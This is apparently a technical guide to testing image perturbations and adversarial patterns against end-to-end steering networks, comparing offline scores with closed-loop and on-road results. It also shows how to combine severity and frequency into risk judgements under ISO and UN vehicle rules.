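| Transfuser | None | 0.23 m | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Transfuser | All | 1.47 m | 65% | 11 | 3 |
| Transfuser | Every 4th | 0.13 m | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Transfuser | Every 11th | 0.22 m | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Interfuser | None | 0.14 m | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| Interfuser | All | 5.13 m | 9% | 2 | 1 |
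| Interfuser | Every 4th | 0.10 m | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Interfuser | Every 11th | 0.19 m | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A count of infractions is hard to interpret without the distance driven. With continuous blur, Interfuser had far fewer collisions in total than Transfuser, but it got stuck after about 100 m. Per kilometre, Interfuser had roughly 19 collisions and Transfuser roughly 15.

Sahu and colleagues also tested electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the image, and digital changes that make objects appear where there are none. In 24 settings across all the disturbances, only every fourth or every eleventh frame was affected. The mean distance from the lane centre stayed between 0.09 and 0.38 m in all 24, yet 20 of the runs included at least one collision or traffic offence. Many of these collisions and offences may be unrelated to steering, because both agents also control the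 throttle and brake.

Sahu and colleagues conclude that disturbances as sparse as two per second can destabilise driving, but their evidence is thin because they report one run per setting on one route. Transfuser had an infraction in all six runs with every eleventh frame disturbed, and none in its single undisturbed run. If the disturbance had no effect and one of the seven runs happened to have no infractions, there would be a one in seven chance that it was the undisturbed run.

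Other results also look like chance. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser's driving score was 0.3 with every frame disturbed, 100 with every fourth frame disturbed and 21.6 with every eleventh. The researchers suggest that the position of the strips matters. This is plausible, but separating that effect from ordinary variation in traffic would take repeated runs. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the disturbed runs but 74 without any disturbance, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. This difference is not evidence that interference improves its driving.

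### Tests of newer driving models

Transfuser and Interfuser date from 2023. Several closed-loop tests from 2025 and 2026 use newer models, but their "adversarial" inputs are often other road users rather than altered images. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, did markedly worse when surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the planners SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive collided in 28.0% and 37.5% of closed-loop tests. After further training on scenes designed to exploit each planner's weaknesses, the rates fell to 12.2% and 19.2%. These figures measure how well a planner reacts to dangerous traffic, so they can't be compared with departure rates for a billboard or a road patch, which measure how often a misleading image causes a departure in an otherwise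 harmless scene.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested vision-language driving models in closed-loop simulation and found that altered text instructions often pushed the car off its normal course and led to new collisions or driving in the wrong lane. The off-road results were harder to interpret because the models often left the road without an attack. In some runs the attack replaced one failure with another, for example when a deviation moved the car away from something it would otherwise have hit. The researchers warn against reading such cases as an improvement. Comparing total failures with and without an attack would hide them, so the tester should compare each attacked run with the same run without the attack.

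Sometimes the test software does part of the steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models, whose default controller can replace the model's steering with an angle towards the next target point on the route. An altered image might then appear harmless only because the camera does not affect the steering at that moment, as with the overridden predictions in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*.

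*Comfortably Stuck* also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97, and a corrected score based on distance reduced it to 0.06. Standing still distorts safety scores in the same way. Under the strongest continuous electromagnetic interference, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 m and finished with a perfect infraction score.

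## Check whether recorded-data scores predict what the vehicle does

A network can process thousands of recorded frames in the minutes that one closed-loop run takes, and a drive in a real car also needs a crew. Testers would therefore like to use recorded-data scores to decide which perturbations need a drive, or to replace the drive. Several groups have checked whether this works by scoring the same networks or perturbations on recorded data and in driving tests.

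### Similar errors, very different driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 steering networks and scored each at several stages of training, first on recorded drives and then on 25 trips through a simulated town. The images had no adversarial changes, so the errors were ones the networks make on ordinary inputs.

Two of the networks had similar average errors on the recording. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. On the recording, the network that crashed had made a large, brief error in a bend, which was a clue to the problem but hardly affected its average. In an even clearer example from the published results, two networks had the same mean squared error of 0.0066 in an unfamiliar town, but one completed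 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

The table shows the absolute value of each score's correlation with the share of completed trips. A value of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Score on recorded frames | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error, with disturbances to the steering during recording | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error, with two side cameras as well | 0.77 |
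| Mean absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong direction (left, straight or right) | 0.65 |
| Share of frames off by more than a set fraction of the correct angle | 0.64 |

The largest improvement came from better data rather than a better formula. The side cameras point 30° to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees after it has gone off course. Errors on those images indicate whether the network can steer back. Scoring shifted and rotated copies of each frame in a perturbation test would make sense for the same reason.

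Summing signed errors over consecutive frames did not improve the correlation, which is surprising because a persistent error moves a car much further than an alternating one. This may be because the researchers then averaged the sums over the whole recording, so a single long error still had little effect. They did not test the largest sum.

Newer networks that output a path instead of a steering angle have the same problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score. With just seven methods, that could easily be due to chance. A score that checks each predicted path for collisions, road departures and progress was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, although with so few methods the true value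 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. One very cautious method ranked third on recorded data but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

### Violations that recorded frames did not reveal

The comparisons so far rank networks. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, asked whether the two kinds of test give the same verdict on a particular scenario. They ran Autumn, Chauffeur and a third Udacity network, Komanda, through 90 simulated scenarios with varying roads, weather and traffic. A scenario failed offline if the mean steering error was 2.5° or more, and failed online if the car strayed about one metre or more from the lane centre. Added up over the three networks, the results were:

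| Mean error on recorded frames | Car stayed within the limit | Car strayed too far |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5° | 44 | 150 |
| 2.5° or more | 2 | 74 |

The recorded frames did not reveal 150 of the 224 violations: 40 of 76 for Autumn, 57 of 72 for Chauffeur and 53 of 76 for Komanda. In one scenario the error stayed below 1° in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m off centre because the small errors accumulated.

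Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that large offline errors always led to violations, although their table has two exceptions. Both were borderline, and the car would probably have strayed further on a longer road. But violations were common overall, occurring in 83% of cases. The rate was 97% when the offline error was large and still 77% when it was small.

Part of the mismatch may come from the threshold. Ul Haq and colleagues set it at 2.5°, which they calculated as the steering error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 s at 30 km/h. That figure matches the result of treating a steering error as a change of heading. The bicycle model, with a 3 m wheelbase, gives 0.68° at the front wheels, so the offline test may have been almost four times too lenient. They report that halving the threshold does not change their conclusion. The rank correlation between mean error and distance from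 the lane centre, which doesn't depend on any threshold, was also below 0.5 for all three networks.

They also searched for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which offline results would be reliable. After more than 700 scenarios, their best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time.

### Seventy-two corruptions and a full-size car

Lambertenghi and colleagues made the most direct comparison in July 2026, with 72 corruptions of camera images and LiDAR data. (LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses.) They tested each corruption in up to three stages:

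1. **Recording.** They applied every camera corruption at five levels to a 128-second drive and compared the network's steering with its own clean output.
2. **Vehicle hardware.** They replayed recorded data on the car's computers and timed the corruption software. Camera corruptions that took longer than 33 ms per frame went no further, because the delay itself could have disturbed the steering. The fog effect, for example, took 288 ms.
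3. **Road.** They corrupted the live camera images while the network steered the Volkswagen at 20 km/h along a street with bends and parked cars but no lane markings. They started at the highest level and moved down after each failure until the car completed the route.

On the recording, 17 of 42 camera entries produced a momentary deviation of more than half a turn of the steering wheel, and 8 had an average squared error above 1.0. (The paper lists 41 camera corruptions.) The next table compares some of these scores with the result on the road. Errors are in squared radians and deviations are in radians of steering-wheel angle, where 3.14 is half a turn.

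| Corruption | Average squared error | Largest deviation | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 6.45 | Completed only at the lowest level |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 3.78 | Completed at the highest level |
| Edge overlay | 0.65 | 3.17 | Completed at the highest level |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | 2.96 | Completed at the highest level |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 2.46 | Oversteered at the three highest levels |
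| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 1.33 | Collided after 96% of the route at the highest level |

Across all pairs of corruption and level, the rank correlation with the failure rate on the road was 0.56 for the squared error and 0.55 for the largest deviation. None of the five worst pairs by squared error was among the five worst by failure rate. This lack of overlap is weak evidence because the published outcomes include 36 camera settings with only one result each, a failure. All 36 tie at a failure rate of 100%, so any choice of the five worst is arbitrary.

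A more useful question is how well a simple screen would have worked. Of the 36 camera corruptions tested on the road, 15 caused a failure at some level and 21 did not. The published scores give these results:

| Screen on recorded frames | Harmful corruptions flagged | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error above 1.0 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 21 |
| Largest deviation above 3.14 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 21 |
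| Average squared error above 0.22 | 13 of 15 | 4 of 21 |
| Largest deviation above 2.9 | 13 of 15 | 4 of 21 |
| Either of the previous two | 14 of 15 | 4 of 21 |

The last three rows look good partly because their thresholds were chosen after the road results were known, and those thresholds would probably do worse on new corruptions. Still, the rows suggest that setting the threshold low enough matters more than choosing between average and maximum. The combined screen misses only one harmful corruption, the high-pass filter.

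These are all corruptions, not optimised attacks. An attacker could search for a perturbation that keeps the offline score low and still takes the car off the road, so the screen's success rate on corruptions doesn't apply to attacks. With about one run per setting, a single result could be chance. The car completed the route when the high-pass filter was one level lower than in the run that ended in a collision, yet its average distance from the reference path was about the same in both runs (0.83 m and 0.80 m, leaving out the last metres before the collision). The study tested one car on one street, where the team had also collected its training data.

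The distances from the reference path need similar caution. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that white balance had almost no effect offline but came with an average distance of 1.02 m on the road. But the same network averaged 1.18 m with clean images in a later test on a longer stretch of the same street, so the 1.02 m may be ordinary driving rather than an effect of white balance.

That later test also shows that corrupting images in software can miss failures, even when the network drives a real car. The network completed the route with the strongest artificial raindrops but failed in all three drives with real raindrops. Across drives in real rain, with mud, in low sun and on wet ground, it completed 1 of 12. After further training on artificially corrupted images, it completed all 12.

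The LiDAR tests used a different driving system, which detects obstacles and plans a path around them. The share of obstacles it lost on recorded data had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with failures on the road. The system failed at all three levels of one kind of noise while still detecting about 95% of obstacles, but it completed the route under another corruption while detecting as few as 65%. The team noticed that the system sometimes lost a vehicle for a moment and then detected it again, which an average detection rate doesn't show.

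### From one simulator to another, and to a small car

A simulator might be a better substitute for driving than recorded frames. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested 32 perturbation types in two simulators, with DAVE-2 networks trained separately for each simulator. They ran each type 50 times per simulator, on ten roads at five perturbation levels. The table shows the share of runs that reached the end of the road.

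| Perturbation | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |
| Shifted image | 20% | 64% |
| Higher contrast | 90% | 52% |

The simulators differ even in which perturbations are worst, and their success rates over the whole published list have a correlation of only about 0.35. The effect of the simulator can't be separated from that of the network in these results, because only one simulator models wheel friction and the two networks were trained on different images.

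Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a simulator with a 1:16-scale physical car on an 11-metre track. They trained separate versions of DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch for the simulator and the car. They tested these models with 19 corruptions and a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance to pull the steering to one side and added to every frame. On the physical car, they added the pattern to the camera image in software rather than using a printed object.

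| Test | Failed in simulation | Failed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions, all networks | 197 of 285 | 206 of 285 |
| Adversarial pattern, DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Adversarial pattern, Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Adversarial pattern, Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

With corruptions, the physical and simulated cars failed a similar number of times, but the physical car's failures were more serious. It left the track for good in 191 runs, compared with 152 in simulation. The adversarial pattern did less harm to the physical car than to the simulated one in 44% of settings and equal harm in the rest. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the pattern.

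They conclude that adversarial tests can stay in simulation, but the evidence is thin. DAVE-2 already had the worst possible severity score in every simulated run, so the physical score could not have been worse. They tested only 36 adversarial settings, with one lap each. An attacker could also account for camera noise when computing the pattern, as von Stein and colleagues did by adding noise to their search in simulation.

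In clean driving, the distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality, but the distribution of the cars' positions on the track did. Comparing only steering angles would have missed this difference.

Stocco and colleagues also tried to predict which tests needed the physical car. Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed in reality. They ran each network several times per frame with random parts switched off and used the spread of its outputs to measure uncertainty. Skipping the tests with low uncertainty would have avoided about half of the physical runs but missed 4 of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. The paper reports the missed severe failures as 5%, which is 4 out of all 86 tests.

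### Steering jitter

*Steering jitter* measures how much the command changes from one frame to the next. For commands u₁ to u_N, Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 study uses the mean absolute change,

J = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ |uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁|.

This value depends on the frame rate, because a smooth turn changes the command less per frame at 30 frames per second than at 10. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022) divides each change by the time between commands and takes the root mean square, in degrees per second.

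They tested their networks in a full-size Lexus on rally tracks, with a safety driver who took over when necessary. Smoothness on recorded drives correlated with driving ability as strongly as mean absolute error did. They also noticed that jerky commands often seemed to come just before the driver had to intervene, perhaps because a network that reacts differently to nearly identical frames can't handle the situation.

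Jitter is easy to compute because it needs no human steering angles or clean copies of the frames, but it does not detect a constant error. On a straight road at 30 frames per second, an error that alternates between 1° left and 1° right every frame produces jitter of 2° per frame, or 60° per second, but hardly moves the car sideways. A constant error of 1° left produces zero jitter, but a car at 20 mph could leave its lane in 1.7 s without a correction.

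High jitter doesn't always lead to failure either. On the Volkswagen, histogram equalisation produced the highest jitter of all the camera corruptions, but the car still completed the route at the highest level. The 2025 benchmark defines jitter differently, as how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, so its values aren't comparable.

### Which errors wash out and which accumulate

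Steering errors that stay on one side accumulate even when each is small, as in Ul Haq and colleagues' example, while errors that switch sides every few frames mostly cancel out. A network that still steers back can keep the car in its lane despite a small bias, so Codevilla and colleagues go too far when they write that a prolonged bias inevitably ends in a crash. The bias becomes dangerous when it is too large for the network to correct or when the perturbation also weakens the correction.

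Where an error happens also matters. On the Volkswagen's route, camera failures clustered in five places, including the start, the middle section with its bends, and a row of parked cars just after a turn. A brief error there can cause a collision that the same error on an open straight would not. Averages over a whole recording hide these differences, so testers should also score bends and narrow stretches separately.

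For screening, these findings support different uses of each figure:

- **Mean absolute error** is a reasonable first ranking. A high value is strong evidence of trouble, while a low one is weak evidence of safety.
- **The maximum** is most useful with a low threshold and a note of where on the road it occurred.
- **Persistence**, meaning the largest sideways displacement that the signed errors would cause over any two seconds or so, has the best physical justification. None of these studies tested it in that form.
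- **Jitter** is a useful extra warning when it rises well above its value on clean frames. Low jitter means little.

Sato and Chen ran the closest test of a displacement score under attack. To compute the score, they steer a simulated car for one step using the lane lines detected in one frame, have it follow the true lane centre from then on, and measure how far it strays. In attacked scenes, this score's correlation with the car's displacement over a full simulated sequence was at least 0.38, compared with at most 0.08 for the usual detection scores. A correlation of 0.38 is too weak for the score to replace simulating the full sequence, but the comparison supports using scores in metres rather than pixels.

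### When a drive is indispensable

Recorded frames can be enough to reject a network, for example when a perturbation causes large errors in the same direction over many frames and nothing between the network and the wheels would stop them. They are not enough to approve a network, because any claim that the car will stay in its lane under a perturbation needs a closed-loop test. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also recommends at least one test on recorded data and one in closed loop.

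Closed-loop testing is especially important when the offline errors are small but mostly on one side, when the perturbation is an object that looks different as the car moves, or when the network has never had to recover from an off-centre position. To save time, testers can start with the perturbations that cause the largest steering errors on recorded frames. They should also run closed-loop tests on a random sample of those that cause small errors, because the failure rate in that sample shows how much the offline screening misses.

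A real vehicle becomes necessary when the result depends on something the simulator does not reproduce reliably:

- the camera's response to printed colours, glare, rain or darkness;
- delays in the computer and the steering motor;
- other software or sensors that may override the network.

A test with a real car is also necessary when two simulators disagree, or when the car passes in simulation by only a small margin. In that test, the perturbation should be physically present and the network should steer the car. Neither Zhou and colleagues' billboard drives nor Sato and colleagues' road trials tested the whole sequence from a printed pattern to a full-size car's path. The first runs should be at low speed on a closed track, with a safety driver.

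## Combine severity and probability into a judgement of risk

The tests give departure rates and displacements in metres for each perturbation. Deciding whether these figures are acceptable and which problem to fix first requires combining severity with probability. Common ways of doing so can rank the same two perturbations differently.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the set of all these triplets.

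An invented example is a misleading patch on a two-lane road.

| Scenario | Passes per 1,000 | Passes at least this bad |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays in its lane | 900 | 1,000 |
| It crosses into an empty lane | 80 | 100 |
| It scrapes a parked car | 15 | 20 |
| It hits an oncoming vehicle | 5 | 5 |

The last column adds up the passes from the bottom row up. Plotting it against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, an exceedance curve for harm instead of degrees. The car may move exactly 1.0 m sideways in each of the last three rows. These rows differ in traffic, so a tester who knows only the displacement can't fill in the table.

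No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a category for everything nobody has thought of and estimate its probability from the fact that no such event has happened yet. This is reasonable for accidents but weak for attacks, because an attacker can look for cases the testers left out. Years without an attack are also little help in estimating how likely attacks are once somebody has published one.

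### Four ways to combine the measurements

Suppose a tester records the largest sideways displacement on each of 100 passes. There are four common ways to summarize the 100 values. The exceedance rate and the exceedance curve are calculated as they are for recorded frames, but using passes. The *expected displacement* is the mean of all 100 values. The *tail mean*, known in finance as conditional value at risk, is the mean of the worst values, such as the worst 10%.

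The next table applies them to three invented perturbations. A moves the car 0.10 m on every pass. B moves it 1.0 m on 10 of 100 passes and not at all on the rest. C moves it 0.70 m on every pass. The thresholds are the distances between the car and the lane line in Sato and colleagues' highway and local lanes.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected displacement | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.70 m |
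| Share above 0.735 m (highway) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Share above 0.285 m (local road) | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Exceedance curve | 100% up to 0.10 m, then zero | 10% up to 1.0 m, then zero | 100% up to 0.70 m, then zero |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 0.10 m | 1.0 m | 0.70 m |
| Mean of the worst 50% | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.70 m |

A and B have the same expected displacement, but B takes the car out of its lane on one pass in ten and A never does. As TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes, an expected value doesn't show whether it comes mostly from many small losses or a few large ones. Averaging displacement is especially misleading because harm isn't proportional to it. A single pass with 1.0 m of drift may cause a collision, even though ten passes with 0.10 m do no damage.

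The exceedance rate differs between A and B, but a car that barely crosses the line raises it as much as one that ends up in the opposite lane. If B moved the car 3 m instead of 1 m, its rate would still be 10%.

The curves for B and C cross, so neither perturbation is worse at every threshold. B causes departures on 10% of highway passes and C causes none, but on the local road C causes them on 100% of passes and B on 10%. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risks whose curves cross have no natural order. An analyst can still rank them by giving each displacement a penalty and averaging the penalties, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information.

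The tail mean shows how severe the worst passes are, but its value depends on the share of passes it includes. It equals the ordinary mean when it includes all 100 passes and the maximum when it includes only the worst one. For B, widening the tail from 10% to 50% lowers the tail mean from 1.0 m to 0.20 m, which looks harmless even though ten cars have left their lane. The tester should choose the share before seeing the results and check how many passes it contains, because the worst 5% of 100 passes is only five values, perhaps all from one start position.

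The exceedance rate at a road's lane width and the tail mean complement each other well for a decision about that road alone. Assessing a system that will drive on many roads requires the whole exceedance curve.

Each of these figures is also an estimate. Kaplan and Garrick show this uncertainty by drawing a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. The 90% curve, for example, gives the frequency that they are 90% confident the true value doesn't exceed. If the 100 passes are independent, B's departure rate of 10% has a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%, and the zeros for A and C are compatible with rates of up to 3%. These limits apply only to passes under the tested conditions. C leaves 3.5 cm to spare on the highway, so its departure rate could rise from 0% to 100% in a slightly narrower lane.

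### Exposure across a fleet

A departure rate per pass becomes a number of departures only when multiplied by the number of passes. If a billboard causes a departure on 0.2% of passes, and cars running the same steering model pass it 10,000 times, the expected number is

10,000 × 0.002 = 20 departures.

If a road carries 20,000 vehicles a day and 2% of them run the model, that many passes take 25 days.

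If the rate is exactly 0.2% and the passes are independent, 10,000 passes will usually produce 12 to 29 departures. The uncertainty in the rate matters more than this chance variation. The rate comes from 3 departures in 1,500 runs with DeepBillboard aimed left on von Stein and colleagues' straight road. Even if those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.04% to 0.58%, or 4 to 58 departures in 10,000 passes.

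The runs also came from 150 different patterns, and an attacker would put up only the most effective one. If all three departures came from the same pattern, which had ten runs, its rate would be 30% and the expected number about 3,000. Ten runs are far too few to rely on, so the tester would have to measure that pattern again.

Cars running the same model also tend to fail together. Suppose the billboard works only in low sun, which occurs on 2% of passes, and causes a departure on 10% of those passes. The overall rate is still 0.2%, but the departures will come on a few sunny evenings, with none during a cloudy month. A trial without incidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

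### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics. It rates each hazard by three properties:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- *Controllability* runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

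A table converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. When all three classes are 1 or higher, the table is equivalent to adding their numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower falls below A.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road safety agency NHTSA, applies the first edition of the standard to lane centring. In one case, a car steers too far and leaves its lane at 40 to 100 km/h on an undivided highway. The result is ASIL D, because a head-on collision could be fatal (S3), cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in these driving conditions (E4), and the driver of a highly automated car may not react in time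 (C3).

They rated excessive steering D at every level of automation, even when the driver is attentive. They rated insufficient steering, such as failing to follow a bend, B when the driver is attentive and D otherwise. A perturbation that pulls the car off a straight road and one that keeps it from turning may therefore belong to hazards with different ratings, even if both cause the same deviation in degrees.

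The measured displacement helps determine severity because, combined with the speed and the road layout, it indicates what the car would hit. The time the car takes to leave its lane helps determine controllability. Sato and colleagues' patch took the car out of its lane in about 0.9 s. Drivers in the simulator study of assistance systems took 1.18 to 1.74 s to react by steering, which supports a controllability rating of C3 for the patch attack.

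Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where a steering failure would be dangerous, not how often the steering fails. The departure rate is therefore not part of any of the three classes, and entering a rate of 0.2% as low exposure (E2) would wrongly lower the rating from D to B. The hazard remains ASIL D whether the steering fails on 0.2% or 98% of passes. The departure rate is used later, as evidence of whether the finished system is good enough.

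The tester must still estimate the injuries a crash would have caused and judge how attentive drivers will be. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance on controllability for automated vehicles and chose C3 for those that can drive without human help.

The second edition of ISO's functional safety standard for road vehicles is current as of December 2026. ISO lists *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis, as due for revision. The consultancy Omnex (2026) says the third edition is planned for the second quarter of 2028.

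A steering network can also steer a car out of its lane without malfunctioning, because a correctly computed output can still be wrong for an unusual image. Ghalan and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 covers such hazards. They add that these standards assume someone can list the ways a system fails, which is hardest for the end-to-end networks that perform best.

For corruptions such as fog, the tester can use a measured rate directly. If a car leaves its lane once per 1,000 km in fog and 1% of its driving is in fog, fog will cause one departure per 100,000 km overall. The tester has to judge whether the simulated fog matches real fog and whether that rate is tolerable.

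### Attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434

For deliberate attacks, the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 replaces probability with effort. The summary of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* describes risk as a combination of attack feasibility and impact. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, explain the scheme:

1. Rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety rating comes from ISO 26262, so a measured displacement enters here in the same way.
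2. Rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low. The less effort the attack takes, the higher the rating.
3. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

The standard doesn't define what each rating means or how to combine the ratings. Abouelnaga and Jakobs therefore also describe an older research framework, EVITA, which assigns points for five kinds of effort and rates feasibility from 1 to 5. The next table applies EVITA's points to a road patch like the one Sato and colleagues tested, but the level in each row is illustrative.

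| Effort | Open-source steering software | Secret steering software |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 10 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Internal to the manufacturer: 7 |
| Access | Up to a day, few targets: 1 | Up to a day, few targets: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 15 | 28 |
| Feasibility | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

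If the attacker needed only a week for the open-source system, the total would fall to 12 and the feasibility would rise to 4, so a guess about one factor can change the rating. The rating of a secret system can also change suddenly, moving towards the left-hand column once somebody publishes its inner workings. Sato and colleagues note that other researchers have already reverse-engineered Tesla's Autopilot.

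None of the five factors measures how often an attack succeeds, so an attack that works on 98% of passes gets the same rating as one that works on 0.2% if both take the same effort. A tester could reflect a low success rate in the time or access the attacker needs for one success, but how to do so is a matter of judgement. The final step also requires judgement, because each company may define its own matrix for the risk value, and two companies with identical measurements can therefore report different risks.

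### ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN regulations

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the safety argument to machine learning. It addresses hazards from an AI component's inadequate outputs as well as from errors and hardware faults. A large steering deviation under a perturbation is an inadequate output. The document sets out properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Measured deviations and rates can support that argument, but someone must still decide which risk is unreasonable. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

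In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved rules for systems that perform the whole driving task, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The existing Regulation 171 covers driver assistance. The new rules, Regulation 185, aren't in force yet. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives the contracting parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do.

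Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and monitor their vehicles in service. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A departure rate from simulation could therefore be evidence in the safety case, and the rate measured on the road would show whether the simulated rate was realistic.

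*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, gives a competent human driver as the benchmark for an automated driving system. The system must prevent injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This could make it hard to excuse a steering deviation caused by a patch that leaves the lane markings intact, since a human driver would probably follow the markings. It is less clear whether an attack is foreseeable, although that is easier to argue once the attack has been published.

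In May 2026 the engineering association SAE proposed wording for the accompanying guidance. Under SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it posed one under the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. The proposed wording sets no limit for either frequency or severity. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance was still a draft, with a review planned for September 2026.

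### Does frequency matter against an attacker?

Many security testers think that only the worst case and its feasibility matter. An attacker looks for the failures that random tests miss, and a low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can retry without penalty.

Others object that this approach spends effort on attacks that rarely work. Almost any network fails under some perturbation if the search is long enough, and a defence can make ordinary driving worse. A manufacturer that ignores frequency may protect its cars against an unusual pattern while the cars still leave their lanes in heavy rain.

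In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish a worst-case scenario, which has the highest consequence that is physically possible, however unlikely, from a worst credible scenario, which has the highest consequence that is still plausible. A feasibility rating is one way to decide what is credible, but it doesn't settle whether an easy attack with a low success rate deserves attention.

How much the frequency of departures matters depends partly on how long the attack lasts. Suppose pattern X causes a departure on 90% of passes and pattern Y on 0.2%, and the authorities remove either one after five departures. On a busy road with 400 affected cars a day, X reaches five after about six cars and Y after about six days. Both cause five departures, so the difference in frequency hardly matters. It matters a great deal on a quiet road with ten affected cars a day, where the pattern fades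 after a month, because X still causes five departures but Y causes only 0.6 on average.

The security view is right when the attacker can test the attack on the same software, can choose when and where to use it, and needs only one success. It is also right when so many cars pass the pattern that even a low rate produces several crashes before anyone reacts. Frequency should guide the decision when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with weather and dirt. It also matters when the attacker can't control the conditions that make the pattern work and few affected cars will pass it.

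Many real cases are mixed. For a printed billboard, the relevant figure is how often the worst pattern found works under varying conditions.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefits that come with it and the cost of reducing it. If a software update would stop an attack at little cost and without harming normal driving, the attack's rarity is no reason to leave it possible. A defence that worsens normal driving needs a much stronger justification.

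### A template for the result

The final statement should separate the measurements from the judgements, so that a reader who disagrees with a judgement can still use the measurements. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | End-to-end steering model, version 4.2, camera only |
| Perturbation and who chooses it | Printed billboard, 15 by 15 squares; the attacker chooses the pattern but not the light or the car's position |
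| Failure rule | The car moves more than 0.735 m from the lane centre |
| Population | 200 independent closed-loop runs at 45 mph on one straight highway, in daylight; none used in the search |
| Frequency | 20 departures (10%; 95% interval 6% to 15%); none in 200 runs with a plain billboard |
| Severity | Mean of the worst 5%: 1.3 m; maximum: 1.6 m; median time to departure: 1.0 s |
| Worst case | Largest deviation found: 6° at the front wheels; no proved upper limit |
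| Exposure | 400 affected cars a day, so about 40 departures a day (25 to 60) |
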